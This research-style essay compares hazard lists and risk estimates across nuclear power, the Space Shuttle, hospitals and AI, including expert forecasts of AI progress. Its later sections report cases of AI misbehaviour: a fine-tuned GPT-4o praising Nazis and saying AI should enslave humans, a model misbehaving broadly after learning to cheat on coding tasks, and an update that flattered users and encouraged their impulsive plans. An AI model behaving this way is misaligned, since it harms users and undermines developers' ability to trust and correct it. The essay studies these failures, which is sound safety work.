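Nobody seems to have published a similar test in which separate teams list the hazards of one AI system. The closest evidence comes from MIT's *AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), which supplied the categories for the MIT Delphi study. Its March 2026 version collects 1,725 risks from 74 published frameworks and sorts them into 24 subdomains, such as fraud, environmental harm and AI systems that pursue their own goals.

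The average framework mentions eight of the 24 subdomains, or a third. The narrowest mentions one and the broadest 20. Only 7% of the frameworks mention risks from several AI systems interacting, and 3% mention the welfare of AI systems. Average coverage was about the same in the first version in 2024, when MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, reported 34% of 23 subdomains, so the frameworks added since are probably not much broader than the earlier ones.

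This comparison is a little unfair because some frameworks cover only one type of AI, such as language models. But Slattery and colleagues had already excluded documents about a single category of risk or a single industry, so most of the rest were attempts at a broad list. In other ways, the figure overstates coverage. A framework counts as covering a whole subdomain if it mentions any risk within it, and one subdomain combines cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm. The subdomains also come from published work, so a risk that nobody has written about can't be counted as missing from a framework.

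Combining frameworks helps less than one might expect because they tend to have the same gaps. If each framework covered a random third of the 24 subdomains, eight together would miss about one on average. But so few frameworks mention interactions between AI systems that eight picked at random have a better than even chance of all omitting them. An assessor would do better to use the repository's full list as a checklist, as Slattery and colleagues suggest.

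According to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025), nine new frameworks added about 200 risk categories to the repository in December 2025. Some of these must be old risks in new words, so the count doesn't show how many kinds of risk are left to find. Estimating that number with the Good-Turing method, for example, would require someone to sort out which categories describe new risks.

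### Lists compared with reported incidents

Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, also compared the two hospital teams' lists with reported incidents. They searched three years of the hospitals' incident database for errors with the same two antibiotics and found 22 within the scope of the analysis. The teams had listed the type of error involved in 13 of them. Seven of the nine incidents the teams had missed involved doses that patients never received, which was the most commonly reported problem.

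The teams met in 2009, and the incidents had happened between January 2006 and January 2009, so the hospitals' records already contained the error that both teams overlooked. It was an unknown known that someone could have found by searching the database before the meetings.

Shebl and colleagues also found that the teams expected errors to be more frequent and more harmful than the reports suggested. The reported incidents had caused minor harm or none, while most of the teams' severity scores for the same errors were between five and seven out of ten. This is weak evidence that the teams exaggerated, because hospital staff don't report every error, and 22 incidents are too few to include many rare disasters.

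Caseley and colleagues cite research by Suokas in which HAZOP identified 71% of the hazards that appeared in accident reports, somewhat more than the hospital teams' 59%. But both figures cover only hazards that had caused a reported event, and Caseley and colleagues point out that a system can reach the end of its life without revealing all of its hazards.

### The Reactor Safety Study and Three Mile Island

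Nuclear power has a longer record. In March 1972 Norman Rasmussen, an engineering professor at MIT, proposed using fault trees and operating data to estimate the total risk from reactors. ANS's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* recounts that the government adviser he met was persuaded but wondered whether they dared to attempt it. The finished study, published in 1975, was based on two American plants and estimated the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year.

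Critics attacked the calculations, and in 1977 the NRC appointed a committee under the physicist Harold Lewis to review them. According to a history by the NRC, the committee praised the method but called some of the calculations "indefensible", and complained that the summary used "soothing tones" and ignored the uncertainty in the estimates. Lewis said in *Nuclear Reactors*, an episode of the television program The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, that his committee had no reason to think the study had overstated or understated the risk, but was sure the study had "greatly understated the uncertainty".

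The study's defenders agreed with him that it understated its uncertainty. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* concluded that the study's average estimate was most likely too high by a factor of 12, and at worst too low by a factor of less than four. But it also concluded that the error bars were too narrow by a factor of 13. The geotechnical engineers had made the same mistake with their embankment, on a much smaller project.

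In January 1979 the NRC said it no longer considered the study's estimate of overall risk reliable, according to a statement quoted by the antinuclear group WISE International. Two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A relief valve had stuck open, letting cooling water escape. The operators misread their instruments, believed the reactor had too much water, and cut back the emergency cooling.

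The accident restored the study's reputation because, as the NRC's history points out, the study had named small coolant leaks and operator error as significant contributors to the risk of a meltdown. Until then, many engineers had worried mainly about a large pipe breaking. But the study had not foreseen this particular sequence of events. It had analyzed two other plants, and its analysis of operator error dealt mostly with forgotten steps. It paid little attention to operators who misunderstood the situation and turned down working safety equipment.

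Three Mile Island therefore supported the study's ranking of dangers better than its probability estimates. A single accident is weak evidence about a predicted rate of 1 in 20,000, and testing such a rate requires operating data from many reactors.

### Fukushima and the count of meltdowns

In March 2011 an earthquake cut off outside power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. A tsunami about 14 meters high then flooded the plant and disabled nearly all its backup generators at once, much as the stuck valve in the earlier example starves both pumps. Three reactors melted down. The plant's designers had prepared for waves of less than 6 meters.

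In 2008 the plant's owner had calculated that a tsunami there could exceed 15 meters, so the wave was not an unknown unknown. But the owner had not yet acted on the result, and the estimates of the plant's risk still left the hazard out.

By then the world's commercial reactors had run for about 14,500 reactor-years. People who compare this record with the predictions disagree about what to count.

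| What counts | Number | Reactor-years | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents with a melted core, worldwide | 3 | 14,500 | 1 in 4,800 |
| Melted cores, worldwide | 5 | 14,500 | 1 in 2,900 |
| Accidents with a melted core, United States | 1 | 3,600 | 1 in 3,600 |

The three accidents are Three Mile Island, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima. Critics of the industry can point to several partial meltdowns in small or early reactors, and counting these would raise the rate. Defenders would rather leave out Chernobyl, because no Western country would have licensed its Soviet design. Counting damaged cores instead of accidents treats the three meltdowns at Fukushima as separate evidence, although they had the same cause.

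If the true rate were 1 in 20,000, we would expect 0.7 accidents worldwide by 2011, and the chance of three or more would be about 4%. The study's figure therefore looks too low for the world's reactors as a group, but it was never meant to apply to all of them. The American record alone is consistent with it, because the chance of at least one accident in 3,600 reactor-years would be about one in six. A rate calculated just after an accident, as in 2011, also tends to be too high. The world's total has since passed 20,000 reactor-years without another meltdown, which lowers the observed rate to about 1 in 6,700.

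### The Space Shuttle

The Space Shuttle's record is a test of the two earlier estimates of the risk per flight, 1 in 100,000 from NASA's managers and about 1 in 100 from its engineers. The shuttles flew 135 missions, and two ended in the loss of the vehicle and crew: Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003. The chance of at least two losses was 39% under the engineers' estimate and about one in a million under the managers' estimate.

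The managers had a motive to prefer a low figure, because a high one would have made the flight schedule hard to justify. Motivational bias is a plausible explanation for the gap, but the figures alone don't prove it. The engineers also knew the hardware better, which could explain some of the difference. And since the managers said they aimed for 1 in 100,000, the figure may have started as a target, although mistaking a target for an estimate would also have suited them.

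The night before Challenger's launch provides better evidence. *Big Bang, Low Bar* recounts that engineers at Thiokol, the company that supplied the booster rockets, argued that it was too cold to launch safely, and their managers formally recommended a delay. NASA officials objected, and one asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. Thiokol's managers then overruled their engineers and approved the launch. This account comes from engineers who had opposed the launch. According to them, the managers reversed their judgment under pressure from a customer, without new evidence that the boosters' seals were safe.

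An AI developer that assesses its own model before a planned release is in a similar position. Wisakanto and colleagues' rule that assessors should have no stake in the outcome would have excluded Thiokol's managers, but also its engineers, who worked for the same company. Independence therefore has to be weighed against knowledge of the system.

### Why quiet years prove little

Before Challenger, the shuttles had flown 24 missions without losing a crew. That record was almost as consistent with the engineers' risk estimate as with the managers'. At the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 per flight, the chance of 24 flights without a loss is 79%.

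The upper limit of about 3/n after n accident-free years, used earlier for the "other" row, comes from a short calculation. If the chance of an accident in any year is p, the chance of n years without one is:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn)

The probability of seeing no accident falls to 5% when pn equals the natural logarithm of 20, which is almost exactly 3. Any rate above 3/n would therefore have produced an accident with at least 95% probability. The 24 shuttle flights ruled out only a risk above about 1 in 8.

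To confirm a rate below 1 in 10,000 per year, an operator needs about 30,000 accident-free system-years. A fleet of 400 reactors would take 75 years to accumulate them. A system with a true rate only slightly below the limit would usually fail this test, because an accident would probably happen within the 30,000 system-years. A system with a true rate of 1 in 100,000 per year would have a 74% chance of passing.

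AI systems can accumulate operating time much faster than reactors. If 30,000 companies each used a model for a year without a serious accident, its developer might claim to have confirmed an accident rate below 1 in 10,000 per company per year. That claim could be reasonable for errors that affect each company separately, such as mistaken refunds. But all the companies run the same model, so they share any flaw that appears only under conditions that haven't occurred yet. A year without accidents at 30,000 companies is hardly better evidence against such a flaw than a year at one.

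### Assessments that found weaknesses

Defenders of probabilistic risk assessment can accept most of these criticisms and still argue that the work made plants safer. An engineer choosing what to repair has to know which weaknesses exist and which matter most, but doesn't need an accurate figure for the total risk. In the example with two pumps and a shared valve, the valve accounts for most of the risk whether it sticks three times as often as the analyst thought or a third as often.

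The Reactor Safety Study made a discovery of this kind at one of its plants, where a few valves separated the high-pressure water around the reactor from low-pressure pipes outside the containment building. If the valves failed, the water could burst those pipes and let radioactive material escape outdoors, bypassing containment. The study identified this as an important part of the plant's risk, and regulators later required plants to test such valves for leaks. The finding was useful whether or not 1 in 20,000 was the right figure for a meltdown.

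Comparing lists brought similar benefits on a smaller scale. The British defense ministry told the winning contractor about hazards it might have missed. At the warfarin clinic, four of the five people in the FMEA group said the workshop had changed how they understood the risks in their work, compared with one of the five in the shorter brainstorming session.

This is a strong argument for carrying out assessments, but it doesn't justify using the total to decide whether a system is safe enough to run. The argument also applies only to hazards on the list. If the assessments of Fukushima had included a 14-meter wave, analysts could have seen that it would flood the generators, several of which were in basements. The owner could then have moved them uphill or sealed the rooms, even if the analysts had badly misjudged how often such a wave would come.

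## AI forecasts and AI failures compared with what experts expected

Experts can underrate a danger they have listed, list it and then dismiss it, or never list it at all. The wave at Fukushima was dismissed. The plant's owner had calculated its height three years earlier, but the risk estimates still left it out. Better estimates would correct an underrated danger but wouldn't help with one that nobody had listed.

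After a failure, people easily find old warnings and tend to remember having worried. A case therefore belongs in one of these classes only if documents written before the event show that it does. For AI, the best such documents are dated forecasts.

### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 specialists and superforecasters, who made forecasts from June to October and could earn money by persuading one another. The specialists' median probability of a catastrophe by 2100 was 20%, and the superforecasters' was 9%. For the extinction medians given earlier, 6% and 1%, the tournament counted extinction as fewer than 5,000 people left alive, as Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* explains. The two groups differed most about AI. AI specialists put the chance that it causes extinction by 2100 at 3%, and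 superforecasters at 0.38%.

The groups differed in more than expertise. About 42% of the specialists and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about these risks. About half of the specialists dropped out, so those who finished may not be typical even of the specialists who signed up.

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what actually happened in AI:

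| What happened | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, an exam covering many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

An outcome that forecasters gave a 9% chance should happen about one time in eleven, so a single one is only weak evidence that they forecast badly. Four misses in the same direction are harder to explain by chance. But all four depended on how fast AI as a whole improved, so they are closer to one large surprise than to four separate ones.

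The experts' forecasts look better than the superforecasters' on AI but worse on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 million from the superforecasters and 0.60 million from the experts. The experts may have expected faster change in every technology, which would explain both results.

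Across all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. Individuals in both groups were no more accurate than simple rules that predict no change or extend the current trend, partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but even the median didn't beat the rule that extends the trend.

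### A virology test that fell early

In July 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, in which 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. The experts' median estimate was 0.3%. It rose to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists by early 2026 on the Virology Capabilities Test, which poses practical laboratory problems. The generalists gave similar estimates.

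*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* also reports that the median respondent expected AI to reach this level after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had reached it by April 2025. The questionnaire named the capability and the respondents put dates on it, so they plainly underrated it rather than overlooked it.

Much of the error seems to have come from misjudging what models could already do. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on test questions from their own specialties, while o3 scored 43.8%. According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, the first model to beat the median virologist was Gemini 1.5 Pro, which came out in February 2024. Matching a top team is harder than beating the median virologist, but anyone who expected the team's score to stand until the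 2030s probably didn't know how good the existing models were. Assessors can fix that ignorance by testing the models, which is easier than learning to forecast.

The capability's early arrival should also have changed the risk estimate. A person's overall estimate must be an average of her estimates with and without the capability, weighted by how likely she thinks each case is. If she puts the risk at 1.5% with the capability and 0.3% overall, she can give the capability at most a one in five chance of arriving in time, because a fifth of 1.5% is 0.3%. Group medians don't have to follow this rule, but these do. Once o3 passed the test, the experts' answers implied a risk of about 1.5%, five times their overall estimate.

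A later panel didn't report such a jump. Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists after models had passed the test (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). Their median probability for a human-caused outbreak in 2028 was again 0.3%, although the definition now also counted outbreaks that cost $1 trillion, which should have raised it. The two panels had different members, which could explain some of the difference. But the first panel seems likely to have overestimated how much a test score would worry them once models had achieved it.

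### Novices in a laboratory

Parry and colleagues mainly asked about a randomized trial, and the forecasters made the opposite mistake in predicting its results. Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three laboratory tasks involved in rebuilding a virus. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use language models from mid-2025, some with biosecurity safeguards removed. The forecasters predicted what share of each group would complete all three tasks.

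| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Median of all forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The actual percentages correspond to about five people in one group and four in the other. These numbers are too small to rule out a modest benefit from the models, but they rule out anything like 27%. The virologists' forecasts were furthest off, even though they knew the work best. There were only 17 virologists, so the ranking is uncertain, and Parry and colleagues don't draw a firm conclusion from it.

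When the forecasters learned the result, their median estimate of the probability of an outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. They still expected the models to become gradually more helpful to novices, with 7% succeeding in a repeat of the trial in 2026 and 11% in 2030.

Experts underestimated how soon AI would do well on a written test of laboratory knowledge, and overestimated how much it would help a beginner do laboratory work. A risk model needs both estimates, and correcting only the first could make its overall risk estimate less accurate.

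### Forecasts of AI progress since 2025

*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares 18 months of AI progress with the predictions of various groups and of Todd himself. By Todd's scoring, superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Those who were too optimistic were mostly the heads of AI companies. Todd thinks that anyone who had expected what these company heads predicted within six months to happen in six to 18 months would have done well.

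His own forecast of AI progress in mathematics was far too low. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would solve 32% of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, which was more than most forecasters expected. AI had reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it passed $100 billion in July.

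Forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. In the AI Impacts survey of December 2024, AI researchers' median date for AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI solution to one of these in September 2026. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving one by the end of 2027. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted rapid progress of this kind, and the AI critic Gary Marcus dismissed his forecast as "pure fantasy".

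Todd gives two reasons for his errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he couldn't tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often forecast halfway between the fast and slow trends. He also misread how benchmark scores grow. After a score doubled from 2% to 4%, he thought of the same improvement from 10% as a rise to 12%, when another doubling would take it to 20%. People in the cause-of-death studies similarly gave estimates that were too close together for causes with very different frequencies.

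Forecasters have done better in other cases. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scored a survey about the year 2025 and found that most of the median forecasts were close to the results. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The exception was Cybench, where the median was 20 percentage points too low. SaferAI's researchers used Cybench to tell their experts how capable an attacker's AI was, so anyone who updates their risk models using a forecast of Cybench scores should expect errors.

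A forecast can also be wrong even when most of its assumptions are right. *Biological Anchors*, Ajeya Cotra's 2020 model, predicted when AI would match general human abilities by comparing the growth of computing power with several guesses at how much would be needed. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* argues that most of the model's assumptions held up, including the then unpopular one that more computing power would keep producing better AI. But the model's dates centered on the 2050s, which Astral Codex Ten considers about 20 years too late. Like an AI risk model, *Biological Anchors* combined several estimated quantities, and reviewers could approve its structure without noticing that its answer was far off.

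Some writers dispute that forecasters expected too little. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff work with AI. At OpenAI, the length of real tasks that AI could finish 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations from benchmarks implied. Hanania's *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology* accepts that those who predicted rapid improvement were right, but asks where the job losses and economic growth are. Todd agrees that large effects on employment and output haven't appeared, but notes that he and most other forecasters didn't expect them by now.

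These accounts are compatible because Todd mostly scores forecasts of benchmarks and revenue, while Naam criticizes people who treat benchmark scores as measures of ordinary work. The virology results show the same pattern, since AI passed a test earlier than expected but there is little sign of that ability in laboratory work.

### From capability forecasts to catastrophe

In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of long-term risks, and none was statistically significant. The results therefore don't support giving more weight to the catastrophe estimates of people who forecast AI capabilities well.

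That result doesn't establish that accuracy is irrelevant. There were only 38 questions, and many concerned hydrogen, nuclear weapons or carbon capture, so someone with an excellent understanding of AI could have an ordinary score. The questions also did little to show whether the participants most worried about AI or those least worried were right. The two groups had largely agreed on 45 short-run indicators, and when people make the same prediction, its outcome can't show which of them has the better theory.

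In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that the strongest believers in AI risk were extreme in their long-range forecasts but not in their short-range ones. They also overestimated how high other people's long-range forecasts would be. Karger and colleagues suggest that participants looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed, and did so more freely when a forecast was less likely to embarrass them, as with one made in 2022 for 2100.

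Disagreement about capabilities explains only part of the gap. When the tournament's organizers asked superforecasters to assume that very advanced AI arrives by 2070, their median probability of extinction from AI more than quadrupled, but only to about 1%, a third of the AI specialists' figure without that assumption. The rest of the disagreement must be about what happens once the AI exists. The first probability in the chain that Wisakanto and colleagues suggest is that the capability exists. The superforecasters' misses on benchmarks are a reason to raise that probability, but they aren't evidence about misuse or the harm that follows. The laboratory trial shows that forecasters can be too pessimistic about a later step.

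Some questions that resolve in 2030 should be more informative. One asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%. The skeptics and the concerned group in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 adversarial collaboration also looked for near-term questions whose answers would change their minds. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31, according to *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*. Questions that could change participants' minds would be a better test than a benchmark score that both sides expect.

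### Emergent misalignment

Forecasting tournaments can test predictions only on questions that someone thought to ask. The best-documented case of an AI danger that nobody had asked about was found by accident. By early 2025, Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues had given GPT-4o a small amount of extra training on computer code with hidden security flaws, to test whether the model could describe its new behavior. They also happened to ask whether it was aligned with human values, and its self-rating was lower than before, so they checked its behavior more broadly. In conversations unrelated to code, its answers now included praise for Nazis, dangerous advice and claims that AI should enslave humans. They called this emergent misalignment.

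In control experiments, training on secure code didn't cause misalignment, and training on the same flawed code mostly didn't either if the user had asked for it for a computer security class. But training on a list of numbers with bad associations, such as 666, could produce some misalignment. The misaligned model could still answer the same question well on one occasion and badly on the next.

*On Emergent Misalignment* describes a survey, conducted before publication, of researchers who didn't know the results. Respondents saw a long list of possible experimental results, with the real ones mixed with other plausible ones, and judged how surprising each would be. They found the real results highly surprising, especially the mention of Hitler and the hostility to humans. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, a follow-up, described this as a sign of "an alarming gap in our understanding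 of model alignment".

The survey shows that experts would have underrated the danger if somebody had listed it. It doesn't show whether anybody had, because the survey itself listed the danger for its respondents. In 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, Evans says that he knows of no theory or argument that predicted the result. He said this afterward, and confirming it would take a search of the older literature. The closest earlier idea is probably the "Waluigi effect", from a 2023 essay, which holds that training a model to be good makes it easier to bring out its evil opposite. The essay didn't say that insecure code would do this, and an assessor who had read it would be unlikely to think of testing a coding model's opinions of dictators. Unless a search finds an earlier prediction, emergent misalignment counts as unlisted.

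Some people doubted that emergent misalignment was a large enough effect to matter. A commenter on *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* objected that the most striking figures depended on hand-picked test questions, or on questions formatted to look like the training data, and that the cleanest replication was unimpressive. The objection was fair for the first results, but other training data have since produced strong effects. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested three models with narrow training in medicine, finance or sports on 168 prompts from outside those fields. The models misbehaved in 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of their answers.

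Researchers can now partly explain why training a language model on flawed code can make it behave badly in other areas. Evans's explanation is that the model is playing the character of an assistant, and the training changes that character. The text the model first learned from contains few characters who are malicious about code but ethical about everything else. A generally bad character also fits the new data and is more familiar from that text. OpenAI's researchers found support for this explanation in a model that wrote in its reasoning about adopting a "bad boy persona".

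Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's internal activity on the test questions before the narrow training partly predicts how well it will answer them afterward. None of the different training schedules they tried taught the model the narrow task equally well while making it behave clearly better elsewhere. Evans still says nobody has a full explanation. Weaker models, for instance, reacted much less to the insecure code, perhaps because they couldn't tell what was wrong with it.

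The original experiment was contrived, since no developer sets out to teach a model to plant security flaws. But Anthropic later got the same effect in a setup close to its normal training, where a model learned to cheat on coding tasks and then misbehaved in unrelated ways. According to Evans, Anthropic also found some unintended misalignment in models it had trained to answer every request, including harmful ones, for its own safety tests. Researchers discovered emergent misalignment only because somebody asked a stray question, but it is now a listed risk that assessors can test for.

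### The flattering update

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model excessively agreeable. It praised users' bad ideas and encouraged their anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later and published an account of what had gone wrong, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

The update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI thinks this weakened the signals that had kept flattery in check. Before the release, the update did well in automated tests and in a trial with a small number of users. None of the tests OpenAI required before a release measured sycophancy. Some of its expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI relied on the favorable results and released the update.

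Sycophancy was already a listed danger. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) had shown that people sometimes prefer a flattering answer to a correct one, which makes user ratings risky to train on. In February 2025, OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, included an instruction not to be sycophantic. It is harder to say whether OpenAI underrated the danger or dismissed it. OpenAI has acknowledged that it discussed the risk and left it out of the required tests, which sounds like dismissal, but it wrote this after the event, and the earlier documents show only that the danger was listed.

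The testers' unease matters because a person using the model could notice that something was wrong before being able to name it, while the automated tests could detect only problems that somebody had written a test for. An assessment that accepts only numbers would leave out such an observation.

### Hindsight and the choice of cases

When the emergent misalignment results came out, several people replied online that they were obvious. One wrote that a model trained to undermine human interests in one area would naturally do so in others. Evans answered that researchers who had seen the possible results, without knowing which had occurred, had not expected this one. The critic, quoted in *On Emergent Misalignment*, accepted this but said he disagreed with those researchers. He may have expected the result himself, but nobody can check because he hadn't written down a prediction beforehand.

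Broad warnings cause a similar problem. Another commentator had predicted that interfering with some of a model's preferences would affect others in unpredictable ways. He was correct, but said the result still surprised him. The MIT AI Risk Repository's category for AI systems that pursue their own goals would also cover emergent misalignment if read generously, but then almost no AI failure could count as unlisted. A stricter standard is whether the warning or category would have led an assessor to run the test that found the problem. The warnings about sycophancy easily meet this standard, but those about emergent misalignment don't.

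The way people choose cases creates the opposite distortion. Emergent misalignment is famous because it surprised researchers, while few people write about the many training runs that turned out as expected. Surprising cases can therefore show that experts sometimes leave out a serious danger, but not how often. A research group could estimate the frequency by asking outsiders to predict the results of all its experiments in advance, including the dull ones, and publishing every prediction.

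The tournament comes closer to this because its organizers fixed the questions in 2022, before anyone knew which answers would be surprising. Its record includes accurate forecasts that drew little attention as well as the Olympiad. But the organizers could only ask about things they had already thought of, so even a perfect score would not show how much they had missed.

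## How developers and regulators allow for risks outside the assessment

A nuclear regulator has to decide whether a reactor may run even though its risk assessment is incomplete, and an AI developer has to make the same kind of decision about each new model. Nuclear regulators have had decades to write rules for the risks an assessment can't cover, while AI companies have mostly written about the dangers they already know.

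### Gaps in a reactor assessment

*Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017), written for the NRC, distinguishes three kinds of uncertainty that come from a lack of knowledge. Parameter uncertainty concerns the figures used in the assessment, such as how often a pump fails. Model uncertainty arises when experts disagree about how to represent something, such as how a pump's seals behave once they lose cooling. Completeness uncertainty concerns whatever the assessment leaves out.

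Analysts know about some of the omissions. A plant may have no earthquake analysis, or there may be no agreed method for estimating the effects of aging equipment or bad management. If such a gap matters to a decision, the plant's operator can extend the assessment or carry out a bounding analysis, a pessimistic calculation meant to show that the missing risk is small. Suppose analysts have left out aircraft crashes. If a plane hits the plant at most once in 10 million years, and they assume that every crash melts the core, crashes add at most 1 in 10 million to the yearly risk of a meltdown, which is negligible next to a total of 1 in 20,000.

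This calculation is impossible for a hazard nobody has thought of. For unknown gaps, Drouin and colleagues rely on methods such as safety margins, and on monitoring the plant and correcting problems as they appear. A safety margin is the difference between what a structure can withstand and what its designers expect it to face. The NRC also relies on defense in depth, meaning several barriers between the reactor fuel and the public, so that one failure isn't enough to cause a disaster. Its 1995 policy statement encouraged wider use of probabilistic risk assessment, but as a complement to these barriers and to fixed engineering rules. The NRC calls decisions made this way "risk-informed" because the risk estimate is only one input.

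Barriers can protect against accidents that nobody predicted. The Reactor Safety Study did not include the sequence of events that later occurred at Three Mile Island, but the containment building kept in nearly all the radioactive material. At Fukushima, a single tsunami exceeded the design margin and disabled nearly all the backup generators. Margins and barriers therefore protect against unexpected events only up to a certain severity, and only if the event doesn't defeat several barriers at once.

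The guidance also deals with one source of error in the numbers. In the earlier example, each of two backup pumps fails to start one time in a hundred, so both fail one time in 10,000. Now suppose the analysts are unsure of the failure rate, and think it equally likely to be 0.1% or 1.9%. The average is still 1%. But the pumps are the same type, so if the rate is 1.9% for one it is 1.9% for the other, and the chance that both fail is:

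(0.001² + 0.019²) / 2 = 0.000181

That is about 1 in 5,500, nearly twice the original figure. Drouin and colleagues call this the state-of-knowledge correlation and tell analysts to account for it when it matters. AI risk modelers could do the same for factors they estimate from the same benchmark. The correction helps only if the true rate lies within the range the analysts considered, so it can't remove a bias that has shifted the whole range.

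The guidance on "consensus models" could also let bias into assessments. Where experts disagree about how to model something, analysts may adopt a model that has been reviewed and is widely used in the industry, and then largely set aside the alternatives. This makes assessments easier to compare, but if the model is wrong, every plant assessment that uses it will contain the same error.

### What AI companies promise to look for

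After a 2024 summit in Seoul, twelve AI companies published frontier safety frameworks, which describe how they intend to manage catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored these frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median overall score was 18%, and the highest was Anthropic's 34%. On the criterion for identifying unknown risks, every company scored between 0% and 10%.

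Under this scoring system, a framework gets 0% if it doesn't mention the subject, 10% if it only acknowledges it, and 50% if it has a structured approach with important gaps. Firm promises score higher than statements about what a company "may" do. Amazon and the Abu Dhabi company G42 indicated that red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws, might reveal new risks. NVIDIA wrote that it might test for "emerging risks". No company described a process for discovering kinds of risk that nobody had listed.

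Stelling and colleagues scored only what companies promised in their written frameworks, so the open-ended red-teaming that Anthropic described in 2022 didn't count. They acknowledge that the scoring takes judgment and that their standard is aspirational. A harsh standard could explain low scores overall, but it doesn't explain well why twelve companies all scored near zero on the same item.

The frameworks handle known gaps poorly too. No company published probabilities or severity scores for its scenarios, so there was no total to add a margin to. Cohere left out AI systems that act or copy themselves autonomously because it considered research into these risks immature. A nuclear analyst without a mature method for assessing a hazard would still have to show that it couldn't add much to the risk before dismissing it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and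 colleagues, 2026) adds that most organizations don't systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems.

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, was more ambitious. It made seeking out "unknown unknowns" one of its main elements and promised a continuing process for identifying new categories of catastrophic risk. Under the April 2025 version, a risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what existing tools allow, and either sudden or impossible to remedy for OpenAI to track it. These criteria are sensible for deciding where to focus testing, but nobody can measure an unidentified danger, so a framework built on them needs a separate way to look for new ones. Stelling and colleagues gave OpenAI a score of no more than 10% for its efforts to find new risks.

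Companies can also remove a risk from the list they track. Future of Being Human's *Orphan risks at the frontier of artificial intelligence*, a 2026 paper by Maynard, compares safety and compliance documents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. OpenAI's 2023 framework tracked persuasion, meaning the use of models to change people's beliefs, alongside cyberattacks and weapons. The 2025 version dropped persuasion, leaving it to usage policies and investigations of misuse. In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate document to meet new legal requirements in California and the European Union, which covers much of the same risk under the name "harmful manipulation".

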